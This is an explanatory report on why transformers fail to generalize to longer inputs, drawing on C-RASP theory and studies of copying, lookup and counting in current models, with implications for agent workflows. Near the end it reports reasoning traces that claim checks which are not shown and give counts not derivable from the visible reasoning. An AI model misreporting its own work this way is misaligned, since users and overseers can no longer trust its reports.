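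A forecaster mostly wants the converse, that a model will fail on longer inputs if the task has *no* program, but nobody has proved this. For copying with repeats and for addition, Huang and colleagues proved that a solution has to become more complex as inputs get longer, so any fixed solution of this kind fails on long enough inputs. A model might still extend from length $n/2$ to length $n$. The theory is weaker still for parity and latest-value lookup. These tasks have no C-RASP program, but the theorem covers idealized transformers that can do everything C-RASP can and possibly more, and it's unknown whether those transformers can do these two tasks.

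The case for the converse rests on experiments. Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and tested them on lengths up to 150, using eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognize in one reading. They had found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. The models extended to longer inputs on the 13 and failed on the four. Membership in TC0, the class of problems discussed in the previous section, would not have predicted which languages the models failed on, since every task they tested is in it.

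### Ten retrieval and copying tasks

Those were small models trained on one task each. Veitsman and colleagues asked whether the same divisions appear in large models trained on ordinary text. In each of their ten tasks, a model either finds the token to the right or left of a key or copies a string forwards or backwards.

| Task | Example input | Answer | C-RASP program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of a unique key | b 7 k 2 d 5; key k | 2 | Yes |
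| Left of a unique key | b 7 k 2 d 5; key k | 7 | Yes |
| Right of the key's first occurrence | b 7 k 2 d 5 k 9; key k | 2 | Yes |
| Left of the key's first occurrence | b 7 k 2 d 5 k 9; key k | 7 | Yes |
| Right of the key's last occurrence | b 7 k 2 d 5 k 9; key k | 9 | No |
| Left of the key's last occurrence | b 7 k 2 d 5 k 9; key k | 5 | No |
| Copy unique tokens forwards | b 7 k 2 | b 7 k 2 | Yes |
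| Copy unique tokens backwards | b 7 k 2 | 2 k 7 b | Yes |
| Copy repeated tokens forwards | b 7 b 2 | b 7 b 2 | No |
| Copy repeated tokens backwards | b 7 b 2 | 2 b 7 b | No |

Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 1.5B, an older model pretrained on general text, on each task separately. The training inputs had up to 100 tokens and the test inputs had 101 to 200. In the longer lookup tests, every occurrence of the key was in the first half of the input, so the model had to look a long way back. All ten predictions held. Accuracy stayed perfect on the six tasks with programs and fell on the other four, even though the model had fitted the training data for all ten. The theory's prediction is always the same for the leftward and rightward versions of a task, so the result is closer to five correct predictions out of five.

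The results for models without fine-tuning were quite different. Veitsman and colleagues prompted Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen2.5 (7B and 32B) with five worked examples and strings of 10 to 50 characters, using 1,500 strings for each length and each of three random seeds. The models copied repeated tokens forwards almost perfectly, although this task has no program, and did badly at first-occurrence lookup, which does have one. They were also consistently better at rightward lookup and forward copying than at the leftward and backward versions, although the theory predicts no such difference.

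The near-perfect copying doesn't contradict the theory. Text is full of repeated words, and these models had surely seen strings of 50 tokens in training, so the test used familiar lengths. The failures at first-occurrence lookup matter more for forecasting. The theorem concerns models that have already learned a task on short inputs, and these models may never have learned first-occurrence lookup or may not have recognized it from the prompt. Lookup scores varied a lot between prompts. A mathematical definition with a worked explanation gave the best results, while examples without instructions generally gave the worst.

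The preference for rightward tasks seems to come from the training text. Predicting the next word often means finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying the word that followed it, which is what induction heads do. Leftward lookup needs an "anti-induction" head, which copies the word before the earlier occurrence instead. Training on ordinary text is less likely to produce these heads. When Veitsman and colleagues disabled the induction heads, forward copying collapsed and backward copying barely changed. Disabling the anti-induction heads had the opposite effect. Fine-tuning on backward copying strengthened the anti-induction heads and largely removed the difference between left and right, but the fine-tuned model still failed on the four tasks without programs.

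### Longer copies and git histories

Veitsman and colleagues tested whether repetition makes longer text harder to copy by asking the same models to copy 1,500 paragraphs of about 500 tokens each. The paragraphs were Lorem Ipsum filler text with the words shuffled and some sentences repeated. They called a token ambiguous if different tokens followed it at different places in the paragraph. After an ambiguous token, an induction head that matches only one token has several candidates for the next token.

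The errors almost always began at ambiguous tokens. In one example, the original ended with "tempora magnam" and a full stop. But "velit" had followed "magnam" earlier in the paragraph, and the model wrote "velit" here too. It then inserted several more words, including a phrase it had already copied, before reaching the end.

Some of this pattern would arise by chance. About 32 of the roughly 72 distinct tokens in a paragraph were ambiguous, and each ambiguous token must occur at least twice, so they probably made up well over 44% of the running text. But chance alone is unlikely to leave almost no errors at the unambiguous tokens. The test doesn't provide an error rate, because Veitsman and colleagues studied where mistakes began and looked only at copies of roughly the right length. They chose those copies because a small mistake in a plausible copy is the hardest kind for a user to catch.

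In a check of the prompts before this test, even the smaller models copied 500 passages of similar length from recent scientific papers without a mistake. Words repeat in scientific papers too, so repetition alone isn't the problem. The meaning of a sentence probably helps a model keep its place, and matching longer stretches of text may help too. A C-RASP program can check any fixed number of preceding tokens, so there is one that can copy text in which no stretch of, say, five tokens occurs twice.

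This suggests assessing the first step of the expense job, copying 40 invoice references, by how long the repeated stretches are, not just by whether the list contains repeats. Every reference starts with the same prefix and year, so the model has to match further back, into the previous reference, to find its place. If that reference is unique, a long enough match identifies the place. Lists are riskier when long stretches recur exactly, for instance when the same block of invoices appears under two headings. This is an inference from the theory, and Veitsman and colleagues did not test it on invoices.

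Veitsman and colleagues also tested a task close to office work, which was copying out a git history. A git history is a list of changes to a software project, each with a seven-character code and a short description. Given histories of 10 to 25 changes, newest first, the models had to write out the changes either in the same order, as one would to undo them, or in reverse, as one would to apply them to another version. The Llama models were nearly perfect in the original order and less accurate in reverse. The Qwen models scored 10% or less even with five changes, so the researchers left them out. C-RASP gives no reason to expect reversal to be harder, so this result fits the training-text explanation better.

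### Program size and an automatic test

Checking whether a program exists is too coarse a test for tasks of limited size. Parity restricted to strings with at most 100 ones has a C-RASP program, because the program can list the acceptable counts (zero, two, four, and so on up to 100). Yet transformers still fail to extend to longer inputs on this version. Listing the cases also works for latest-value lookup if a supplier has had at most 20 rates, and any task with a maximum input length has some program. Every real job has a maximum length, so a forecaster who asks only whether a program exists would predict success at everything.

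Zetzsche and colleagues propose looking at the program's size instead. They proved that for two restricted versions of C-RASP, the number of training examples needed to guarantee length generalization grows at most exponentially with the size of the smallest program, whereas the previous bound was doubly exponential. The check "more than $k$ a's" has a short program because writing $k$ takes only about $\log k$ digits. The number of examples it needs therefore grows at most polynomially with $k$. Parity with up to $2k$ ones needs a list of $k+1$ cases. They also proved that these versions of C-RASP have no program of size $\log k$ for parity, so the bound on the number of examples is exponential in $k$.

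To test this, they trained identical four-layer transformers with values of $k$ from 2 to 64, on strings of up to 50 symbols for the smaller values and 256 for the largest. At two to three times the training length, accuracy on the "more than $k$" task was at least 93.8% for every $k$. The models failed on restricted parity at moderate $k$. This fits the theory, but the exponential figure is an upper limit on the examples needed, so training may need fewer. The ranking of tasks by program size looks more trustworthy than example counts calculated from program size.

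Finding the program, or proving that there is none, used to take an expert. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm that does this automatically for regular languages. The algorithm takes an algebraic description of how each string of inputs changes the state of the machine that recognizes the language, and runs in time polynomial in the size of that description. Such a test is useful because similar-looking tasks can differ in ways few people would guess. For example, one language consists of strings built from the blocks "ab" and "bbaa", and another of strings built from "ab" and "aabb", but transformers extend well to longer inputs on only one of them.

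Yang and colleagues tested the method on 125 languages. They trained models on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. The models had to report the machine's state after every symbol. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect well beyond the training range on languages with a C-RASP program, but collapsed on the others, usually soon after length 50.

Their method of selecting models favored success, though. For each language, they tried up to 1,000 random starting points until they had five models that were perfect on short strings, and their main graph plots the best of these. The successes are therefore good evidence that training can find a solution that extends to longer strings, but weaker evidence that an ordinary training run will. The failures are more convincing because even the best of the selected models failed. The models had no positional encoding, the component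 that normally marks each token's position.

Yang and colleagues point out that an agent following a workflow also has to track the state of such a machine. For example, events might move a purchase order from draft to submitted to approved. In principle, the algebraic test could be run on the workflow diagram before the agent is deployed. A workflow would fail the test if later events can overwrite the status and any number of irrelevant events can occur in between, because finding the current status is then the same problem as latest-value lookup.

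### Whether written reasoning extends

Written reasoning lets a model overcome the limits of a single pass, as with the five cups. But to write each new line, the model has to find the latest state in its earlier text, which gets longer with every swap. So reasoning that works for 30 swaps may fail at 60, for the same reasons that lookup and copying fail on longer inputs.

Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) made this precise in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*. If the vocabulary is fixed and a C-RASP program can produce every step of the reasoning, then the yes-or-no problems the model can solve this way are all in TC0. That excludes the five-cups problem unless TC0 equals NC1. This is consistent with the earlier results, which concern whether suitable weights exist, not whether training finds them.

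Kraus and colleagues also propose two format changes that remove the barrier. The first adds signposts, which are unique labels attached to the items in the input and used again in the reasoning, so the model doesn't have to rely on position to find its place. The second records every change with both the old and the new value, so the order of the changes no longer matters. If the log shows a rate going from 4.10 to 4.25, then to 4.40, then back to 4.25, the current rate is the one that has been entered more often than it has been left, and C-RASP can compare those two counts. They proved that, with both changes and an unlimited supply of labels, written reasoning can carry out any computation in a form that extends to longer inputs.

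Real models have a limited vocabulary, but a finite set of labels would be enough because their context is limited too. Kraus and colleagues trained 25-million-parameter transformers on problems of length up to 30 and tested them up to 60. On parity, ordinary written steps failed beyond the training length, while steps in the value-change format worked at twice that length. On shuffles of five objects, signposts alone extended the range to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding value changes improved the results. These figures come from the three random seeds that did best on validation data, which included longer problems.

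The formats also helped models without extra training. Kraus and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 24B and Qwen2.5 7B logical formulas and shuffles of length 10 to 30, with 100 problems at each length. Prompts whose examples used numbers as signposts generally improved accuracy, especially on the longer problems. In another test, the models read code that repeatedly reassigned variables and had to give the final values without writing out their reasoning. All three did much better when a comment on each line recorded the old and new values.

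Numbering the lines of a file takes little work and may help the expense agent. Adding old and new rates to the supplier's file is less attractive, because a script that can do this already has the latest rate and could simply report it. The value-change format seems more useful in notes the agent writes for itself.

### Using C-RASP to forecast

Huang and colleagues' guarantee covers transformers that learn a separate code for each position and those with no positional encoding. Llama, Qwen and many other modern models instead use rotary encodings, which make attention depend on the distance between tokens. Kraus and colleagues cite a proof that C-RASP can express what transformers with rotary encodings compute. This supports the negative predictions but doesn't guarantee that training finds solutions that extend to longer inputs. Veitsman and colleagues trained small rotary models from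 scratch, and most of the results matched the theory. The exception was copying unique tokens, which has a C-RASP program but did not extend perfectly when they trained models on it directly. Copying worked when they trained a model on lookup and applied that model repeatedly.

The predictions also depend on the rest of the architecture. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) describes models that run the same layers repeatedly, with more rounds for harder inputs. Given suitable training, these models handled longer inputs better than standard transformers did on copying, parity and addition. A forecast based on C-RASP could therefore become outdated if developers changed the architecture, even though the mathematics would still be correct.

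A bigger difficulty is that nobody outside the developer can say what counts as a "longer" input. In the experiments, the researchers chose the training length, such as 50 or 100. A model trained on trillions of tokens has seen lists, logs and tables of many lengths, and the longest familiar example differs from task to task. Veitsman and colleagues did not analyse the training data of the models they prompted, and they leave open whether length generalization still matters for a model whose training covers very long inputs. Length may also not be the right measure. The same models copied 500 tokens of a scientific paper perfectly but made mistakes copying 500 tokens of shuffled Latin, so the amount of repetition can also make an input unfamiliar.

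For an off-the-shelf model, C-RASP can rank steps by how likely they are to fail as inputs grow, but it can't predict the input size at which failures begin. A company that fine-tunes its own model knows the largest input in its training examples for that task. If those examples contain at most 100 records, the company has good reason to distrust the model's latest-value lookups in files of 200.

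## Measurements on current models: exact copying

C-RASP predicts that models will have trouble copying text in which long stretches recur. The tests described so far used GPT-2 and some older Llama and Qwen models. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang et al., 2026) tested copying in five much stronger models in June 2026: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus. All five got a substantial share of the copies wrong. Accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, often to well below 50%, even though the inputs were far shorter than these models can read.

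### Binary strings and sensor readings

In the simplest test, the models had to copy strings made from two different symbols. The strings were 128 to 4,095 symbols long, divided into five length bands of 50 strings each. Wen and colleagues picked symbols that each model reads as single tokens, so awkward token boundaries couldn't cause the errors. A copy counted only if every symbol was right. This is a strict standard, since a model that makes one mistake in about 1,400 symbols will get half of its 1,000-symbol copies wrong.

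The strings were deliberately repetitive. One kind starts as a single symbol, and each step adds a random symbol followed by a copy of everything before that symbol. For example, 0 might become 010 and then 0100010. In a string of 4,095 symbols built this way, the first 2,047 symbols are identical to the last 2,047.

The other kind was a random mix of 95% a's and 5% b's, which gives runs of a's that average about 19 letters. This version was flawed because the letters had spaces between them, but the instructions told the model not to add spaces inside the sequence. The grader ignored spacing, but a model that dropped the spaces would have put several letters into each token, so its copy would not have matched the source token for token.

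The third task was closer to office work. The models received 200 to 500 sensor readings separated by commas, such as the positions of a pendulum, and had to write them out as a Python list. Every signal repeated exactly after 2 to 10 readings, so a list of 500 might contain the same five numbers 100 times. Noise in real measurements breaks up such patterns, so the risk there is probably lower than in this test.

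In these tests, longer inputs usually contained longer repeats too, so it's hard to tell which of the two lowered accuracy. In a further test, Wen and colleagues kept the length at 1,000 letters. They repeated a block of 4 to 10 letters until the string was full, then changed each letter with a probability between 2% and 30%. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus were all least accurate when most of the blocks were still intact, whereas a person would find a string with more changes harder to copy.

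### Copying by position and by context

A model can copy by position, writing the seventh symbol by looking up the seventh symbol of the source, for example. It can also copy by context, as induction heads do, by searching the source for the last few symbols it has written and then writing the symbol that follows them there.

Suppose the source is "a b a b a b b" and the model has correctly written the first six symbols. If it matches the last two, "a b", it finds three places in the source, two followed by a and one by b, so it will probably write a, which is wrong. Matching three or four symbols produces a tie between a and b. The model must match at least five symbols, "b a b a b", to find the right place. If the source had begun with 20 more rounds of "a b", it would have to match at least 45.

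Copying by position avoids this problem, but with rotary encodings the model has to find each source token by its distance. That distance is slightly more than the length of the string being copied, so it is a little over 100 tokens for a 100-token string and a little over 200 for a 200-token string. The model therefore has to work out the length of each new string before it can locate the source tokens.

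Wen and colleagues conjecture that large models copy using an unreliable mixture of two methods, one based on position and the other on context. The position method works only at familiar lengths and the context method fails on repeated text, which would explain why accuracy falls with both length and repetition.

### What the weights could do and what training finds

Wen and colleagues proved that no one-layer transformer can copy every string of up to five symbols from a two-symbol alphabet if its attention depends on position only through the distance between tokens. Such a transformer has no earlier layer to compute the string's length, so it can't adjust how far back it attends.

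Two layers are enough to copy a string by position. The first can compute how far each token is from the markers around the string, and the second can use those distances to line up the copy with the source. In Wen and colleagues' construction with rotary encodings, a network of fixed width whose weights have total size at most $\rho$ can copy strings of lengths up to the order of $\rho^2/\log\rho$. Longer strings need larger weights, which fits Huang and colleagues' earlier proof about copying. Current models have dozens of layers, so a lack of expressivity is unlikely to explain their failures on a few hundred sensor readings. The more likely reason is that training favours something other than copying by position.

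Experiments with small models support this. Transformers trained on random two-symbol strings of up to 100 symbols copied such strings perfectly but did poorly on strings dominated by one symbol, as expected if they copy by matching context. When the training data also included strings dominated by one symbol, the models copied every kind of string almost perfectly, but only up to the lengths they had trained on.

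Wen and colleagues also examined the attention inside a two-layer model as it failed on a 100-symbol string. Some attention went to the markers around the string, and some followed the local context. In the final layer, the model attended to the right source token but also, at regular intervals, to wrong ones nearby. Nobody has examined GPT-5.5's attention like this, so for large models the mixture is still a conjecture based on their error patterns. More training may not fix the failures, since fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on lopsided strings didn't remove them.

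Changing the positional encoding helped much more. Wen and colleagues' encoding, 2D-RoPE, gives each token a row and a column, with a new row after every line break. If the source and the copy start on separate lines, each copied token is in the same column as its original or a fixed number of columns away, whatever the length of the string. They pretrained 1.4-billion-parameter models on ordinary text and fine-tuned them to copy strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. At twice the maximum training length, the model with standard rotary encodings got 26.8% of copies right and the 2D-RoPE model got all of them right. At four times that maximum, the scores were 0% and 92%. The two models did about equally well on common-sense questions.

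### Strings of a single letter

Copying "bbbb…" amounts to counting, because the next letter is always the same and the only difficulty is knowing when to stop.

*Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared how GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5 copy repetitive and random strings. The strings were 30 to 3,000 lower-case letters long, with 50 strings for each of five lengths. The models copied random strings almost perfectly. When a string was a single repeated letter, or long blocks of the same letter, they sometimes wrote far too many letters or stopped early. Qwen3.5 returned nothing for 69 of the 250 single-letter strings and 43 of the 250 block strings, but it always answered on random strings. The grader allowed stray quotation marks and extra lines, so formatting explains little of the difference.

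The good results on random text suggest that length does little harm by itself, at least up to 3,000 letters. In a random string of that length, the chance that some six-letter stretch occurs twice is about 1.5%, so matching six letters is nearly always enough to find the right place. By contrast, one of OpenAI's tokenizers turns a run of 300 b's into 75 identical tokens, so every match looks equally good and nothing nearby marks the end of the run.

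Guo and colleagues also proved that some transformers, however wide, must fail on long enough runs. The proof relies on rounding. In one common 16-bit number format, adding 1 repeatedly gets stuck at 256, because 257 rounds back down. Attention adds up contributions from earlier tokens, and when these are identical, the sum can get stuck in the same way. After that, another b doesn't change the model's next-token probabilities, so a model that correctly writes the last b will write another, and continue until it reaches its length limit.

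This theorem probably doesn't explain the overruns in real models, although the failure it predicts looks very similar. It covers only models whose sole positional information is a bias on attention that stops changing beyond some distance, which excludes rotary encodings. With 16-bit numbers, it also guarantees failure only after more than 65,000 repeats for each layer, although the sums could get stuck much earlier.

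The small models that Guo and colleagues trained are more informative about rotary encodings. The training strings had up to 2,000 letters, and a tenth of them consisted of one repeated letter. Close to the maximum length, six-layer models with rotary encodings copied 97% of random strings, 81% of strings made of blocks averaging about 100 letters, and 26% of strings of one repeated letter, though the last figure varied widely between the three training runs. All of these strings were within the training range, so keeping inputs shorter than the longest training example doesn't guarantee reliable copying of highly repetitive data.

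Guo and colleagues' alternative encoding fixed this with only two layers. It records a token's distance from the start of the string as remainders after division by 5, 7, 11 and 13. Together these remainders identify every distance up to $5 \times 7 \times 11 \times 13 = 5{,}005$, after which they repeat. The trained models copied all three kinds of string perfectly up to 2,000 letters and almost perfectly from there to 5,000. At 5,008 letters, they copied fewer than 1% of random strings correctly. Here the input size at which failures begin could be predicted from the model's structure to within a few letters, but only because the researchers had designed the encoding.

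### Contracts, papers, code and keys

Agents copy passages from longer documents more often than they copy whole strings. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested passage copying by having models extract clauses from contracts, quote passages from scientific papers, explain and then reproduce pieces of Python code, and copy invented private keys, which are long random sequences of letters, digits and symbols. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched exactly.

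| Model | Contracts | Papers | Code | Random keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56.0 | 77.2 | 97.4 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 41.8 | 80.0 | 90.8 | 78.4 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 33.3 | 80.0 | 65.5 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3 | 77.2 | 80.4 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned on each task | 96.5 | 94.5 | 97.8 | 90.0 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro was nearly perfect on random keys but got little more than half of the contract clauses right. The contract task also required the model to decide where each clause began and ended, and to put the clauses into JSON, a structured data format, so the lower score doesn't show that legal English is hard to copy. The task with papers also required finding the right passage. On that task, the much larger DeepSeek model scored slightly below GPT-4.1 nano, which suggests that the scores don't measure copying alone.

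The last row of the table supports the same conclusion. Fine-tuning on only 658 contract examples raised Qwen3-8B's score from 16.3% to 96.5%. Those examples probably taught the model where a clause should start and stop and how to format it, more than how to reproduce words.

Zhang and colleagues found both wrong characters and boundary errors. In one key, a model wrote "Ipv" where the source had "IPv", but copied the surrounding text correctly. In a passage about a laboratory procedure, a model stopped after the first sentence because the full stop looked like a natural end. Other copies continued past the end of the requested passage. An experiment suggests that boundary errors were common. The researchers restricted three small models to tokens that continued the source text, which should prevent most wrong characters. The average score on papers rose only from 62.3% to 62.5%, and the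 average on random keys didn't change.

### Enforcing the copy during decoding

Since that rule couldn't determine where copying should stop, Zhang and colleagues built CopyGen, a small trained add-on that controls copying during generation. It compares the end of the model's output with the source. If at least five tokens match, it decides whether to start copying and estimates how many tokens to take. It then checks the proposed passage by comparing the model's score for each source token with the score for the highest-scoring alternative. When the model copies correctly, the gap is usually large, and mistakes cluster where it is close to zero. CopyGen adds a learned correction to these scores and keeps the passage up to the first token that fails the check.

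CopyGen raised the exact-match rate from 51.9% to 70.3%, averaged over the three small models and all four tasks. Random keys improved most, from 54.5% to 88.4%. Contracts improved only from 13.7% to 23.6%, which makes sense if most of the difficulty there lies outside the copying. Output was about 15 times faster because CopyGen can add a long passage in one step.

Fine-tuning alone did better, averaging 91.3%, and the two together reached 95.2%. CopyGen also needs training on the right kind of material. A version for Qwen3-8B trained on papers and code did not improve results on contracts. CopyGen requires the model's internal scores for every token, so it suits companies that run their own models better than those that use one through a provider's interface.

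### Which agent steps resemble these tests

The exact scores will soon be out of date. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, and three of the five models that Wen and colleagues tested had reasoning turned off or set low. The difference between varied and repetitive text will probably last longer, because it appeared in every large model they tested for it and in small models trained from scratch.

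Like the random strings, hashes and access keys are easy for a strong model to copy because almost no stretch occurs twice, though a person would find them tedious to copy by hand. But the two smaller, cheaper commercial models in the table got about a fifth of the keys wrong, although those keys were much longer than a typical 40-character hash.

These results are harder to apply to account numbers. A single account number is shorter than anything in these tests, even if it contains a row of zeros. Errors are more likely to come from long lists in which many account numbers share most of their digits, because the model could copy a shared run of digits and then continue with the wrong number. None of the three studies tested such lists.

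Numeric series are the closest match to the strings that the models failed on. A ledger column with 0.00 in most rows, or hourly readings from a machine that is usually idle, has the same long runs. The likely error is a missing or extra value, which is hard to see in a list of 300 numbers and shifts every later value.

Coding agents often make search-and-replace edits, in which they quote the old text and supply the new text. DeepSeek V4 Pro's 97.4% on code is encouraging for this kind of edit, but the grader ignored extra blank lines and uniform shifts in indentation, and an editing tool may not. If the agent misquotes the old text, the tool usually can't find it and reports an error. Files with several nearly identical functions are riskier, because the agent may quote the wrong function perfectly, and the tool will then edit that function without reporting an error.

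The tests have little bearing on steps such as entering a customer's name in a form or quoting a distinctive paragraph, something even the older Llama and Qwen models did well.

The expense agent could make more errors copying the amounts than copying the 40 invoice references, which are all different. If 30 of the 40 invoices are mileage claims for 25.00, a model that copies the amounts as a separate list could easily leave out one 25.00, and the later amounts would then go to the wrong invoices. Copying each reference together with its amount should help, because it gives every 25.00 a different context. If the tool can read the file, the agent can pass the file's name and the row numbers instead of copying the references and amounts.

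## Measurements on current models: counting and tracking changes

A model that writes too many letters when copying "bbbb…" has lost count. *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (Dai and Fan, 2026) measured how far 205 models can count identical items, including some released as late as August 2026. The median model lost count at about 50 items and the best one at 627, although many of them can read a million tokens. GPT-6 and Claude Fable 5.2 were released too late to be included.

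### How the test defines counting capacity

Dai and Fan gave the model a list such as "a, a, a, a" and asked it to return the number of a's as a single integer, without using tools. They asked one question at each list length, starting from one item, and marked an answer right only if the count was exact.

A model's counting capacity is the length at which it goes from mostly right to mostly wrong. The first mistake would be a poor measure, because in 284 of the 296 measurements the model was right again at some greater length. (Many models appear twice, with reasoning on and off.) The capacity therefore comes from a fit to all $n$ answers. Cut the record after the first $k$ answers, and let $c_1$ be the number of right answers before the cut and $c_2$ the number after it. The rates of right answers are then $p_1 = c_1/k$ and $p_2 = c_2/(n-k)$, and the log-likelihood of the record is

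$$\ell(k) = c_1 \ln p_1 + (k-c_1)\ln(1-p_1) + c_2 \ln p_2 + (n-k-c_2)\ln(1-p_2).$$

The capacity is the $k$ that maximizes this, provided that $p_1 > \tfrac12 > p_2$. The two rates must also improve on a single rate by more than $\ln n$, so that a stray mistake near the end doesn't create a boundary.

This method works well for finding the length at which accuracy collapses, but with only one question per length, it can't measure how reliable a model is at shorter lengths. A model with a measured capacity of 100 may not count 80 items correctly 99% of the time.

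### Where models lose count

Accuracy fell abruptly, typically from above 80% to below 20% as the number of items increased by about a tenth of the model's capacity. Claude Fable 5, for example, was right at least 80% of the time at 313 items but at most 20% of the time at 345.

Capacity has grown slowly. The median rose 1.6-fold, from 35 for models released in 2023 to 56 for those released in 2026, while the median context window (the amount of text a model can read) grew about 80-fold. The 2023 group has only four models, so this comparison is somewhat unreliable. From 2024 to 2026, the median capacity roughly doubled and the median context window grew about eightfold.

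Newer models aren't reliably better, either. Claude Opus 4 to 4.6 had capacities between 573 and 627, but Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 had capacities between 109 and 179. Using Opus 4.6's capacity to predict its successor's would have given an estimate about four times too high.

The format of the list also affects how far a model can count. Claude Sonnet 4.6 counted 370 a's separated by commas but only 42 separated by section signs (§). Dai and Fan tried 11 combinations of symbol and separator on 16 models. Differences between models accounted for 77% of the variance in the logarithm of capacity, and differences between formats for 6%. Among six open-weight models with more similar capacities, the figures were 39% and 30%. So the ranking of models mostly stays the same across formats, but a given model's capacity may not. Even in the same format, two scans of a model can differ by 20% to 30%.

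Many of the wrong answers were off by a round number. Gemini 3.7 Flash was exactly 100 short in 32 of its 47 wrong answers beyond its boundary, and the last digit was usually still right. A person checking the total might look for a slip of one or two and not notice 197 in place of 297.

Such errors are distinctive enough to identify a model. Dai and Fan scanned eight Claude model names offered by a reseller and got nearly the same wrong answers from all of them. The reseller confirmed that it was serving one model under all eight names. If a company is unknowingly using a different model from the one that was tested, the measured limits are of little use to it.

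### Explanations from theory

Barbero, Banino and colleagues reported counting failures on repeated symbols in 2024. In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, they asked Gemini 1.5 to count ones, and it answered 100 far more often than any other number. They proved that if information about position fades with distance, rounding eventually makes a long run indistinguishable from one with an extra token. Guo and colleagues' later proof about copying is similar. In Gemma 7B, the states for two strings of ones that differed in length by one token were nearly indistinguishable at a length of about 50. Adding commas kept the states further apart in a copying test.

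This effect, called representational collapse, probably doesn't fully explain the newer results. Dai and Fan put a comma after every item, and the models still miscounted. They also fitted a linear formula to the internal states of six open-weight models to estimate the count. Just past the boundary, the estimate from an early layer still rose with the true count in all six models, though only slightly in one. The estimate from the last layer fell as the true count rose. The models evidently still held some information about the number of items, but it didn't reach the answer. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports something similar in Llama 3.2, where the count is readable at the same layer where the wrong answer forms.

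Counting is also harder when a list contains many different symbols. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) analyses the task of counting how often a given token occurs. Suppose there are $m$ distinct tokens and the network represents each as a $d$-dimensional vector. If $d \ge m$, every token can have its own dimension, and a single layer can keep a separate count for each. If $m \ge 2d$, the counts interfere with one another, and on some lists of length $n$ the error is at least of order $\sqrt{n}$.

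A network can avoid the interference by attending only to tokens that match the one being counted. Attention weights add up to one, so each of $c$ matching tokens gets a weight of $1/c$, and the network has to convert that fraction back into $c$. At 300 matches, it has to distinguish 1/300 from 1/301, a difference of about 0.00001. Yehudai and colleagues proved that the part of the network that converts $1/c$ to $c$ must grow in proportion to the length of the list.

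They also give a lower bound on the error for networks of any depth. On some list of $N+1$ tokens,

$$\text{error} \;\ge\; \frac{N}{2} - \frac{KR}{m^{1/d}-1},$$

where $R$ limits the size of the token vectors and $K$ limits how much the network can amplify small differences. At realistic sizes this bound has little force. With 200,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, the denominator is about 0.003, so the amount subtracted is more than 300 times $KR$. For a deep network that will usually exceed $N/2$, and the formula then guarantees only that the error is larger than some negative number.

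The experiments are better evidence. Yehudai and colleagues trained small models from scratch, and these counted less accurately as the number of distinct tokens grew past the number of dimensions. They also failed on lists longer than those in training. Four pretrained models with two to four billion parameters also counted less accurately on longer lists. Dai and Fan also found that mixed lists are harder. When they scattered the target symbol among others, the six open-weight models answered only 10% to 48% of questions correctly without reasoning, at counts well below their capacities for identical items.

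Transformers can still represent counts. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (2025) proves that they can even test polynomial inequalities between counts.

### Why reasoning often fails to help

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off and found that the median change in counting capacity was zero, although the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) argued that written reasoning should help in principle, because under ideal assumptions a model that updates a written total one item at a time can count perfectly.

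Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two. Sixteen of the 77 models hit the output limit with reasoning on, so the test may have underestimated their capacity. Quadrupling the limit for those 16 raised the median change only from zero to one item, though ten still had no settled boundary.

According to Dai and Fan, reasoning helps only when the model can write down a running value and tie it to a place in the text. An agent that has written "balance after invoice 212: 4,310" can find invoice 212 again and continue from there. When counting a's, a note such as "47 so far" does not help the model find the 48th, because all the a's look the same.

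To test this, they gave three models tasks whose intermediate results can be tied to a place. Claude Sonnet 5, which could count only 89 identical items, followed a chain of 299 links from word to word before reaching its boundary. It also kept a running total correct through 320 additions and subtractions, the most tested. GPT-5.6 Terra didn't collapse on the running total either, but about 5% of its answers were wrong. Step 4 of the expense job, which updates an account balance 60 times, closely resembles the running-total task. Sixty updates looks safe from a sudden collapse, but a 5% error rate would still justify checking the balance.

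Dai and Fan also read 697 reasoning traces that ended in a wrong count. In 434 of them, the final number couldn't be derived from the visible reasoning. Some traces included claims that the list had been checked several times but showed no counting. Others numbered the items but continued past the end of the list, and one of these reached 1,000 and then described the count as only "a simulation". This is weaker evidence than the comparison of tasks, because traces don't necessarily reveal how a model reached its answer and some providers show only a summary.

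### Copying the list into a tool call

An agent that leaves the counting to a tool may still have to copy the list into the tool call. Dai and Fan gave two models the same kind of list and forced them to pass it, word for word, to a tool called record_sequence. Gemini 3.7 Flash made exact copies of lists up to 420 items long, and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 448. On longer lists, Gemini left out blocks of items, making its copies 50 to 200 items short, while Claude duplicated material, adding as many as 475 items.

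In these cases, the tool call succeeds and the code returns an exact count of an inaccurate copy of the list, so nothing alerts the agent or its user to the error.

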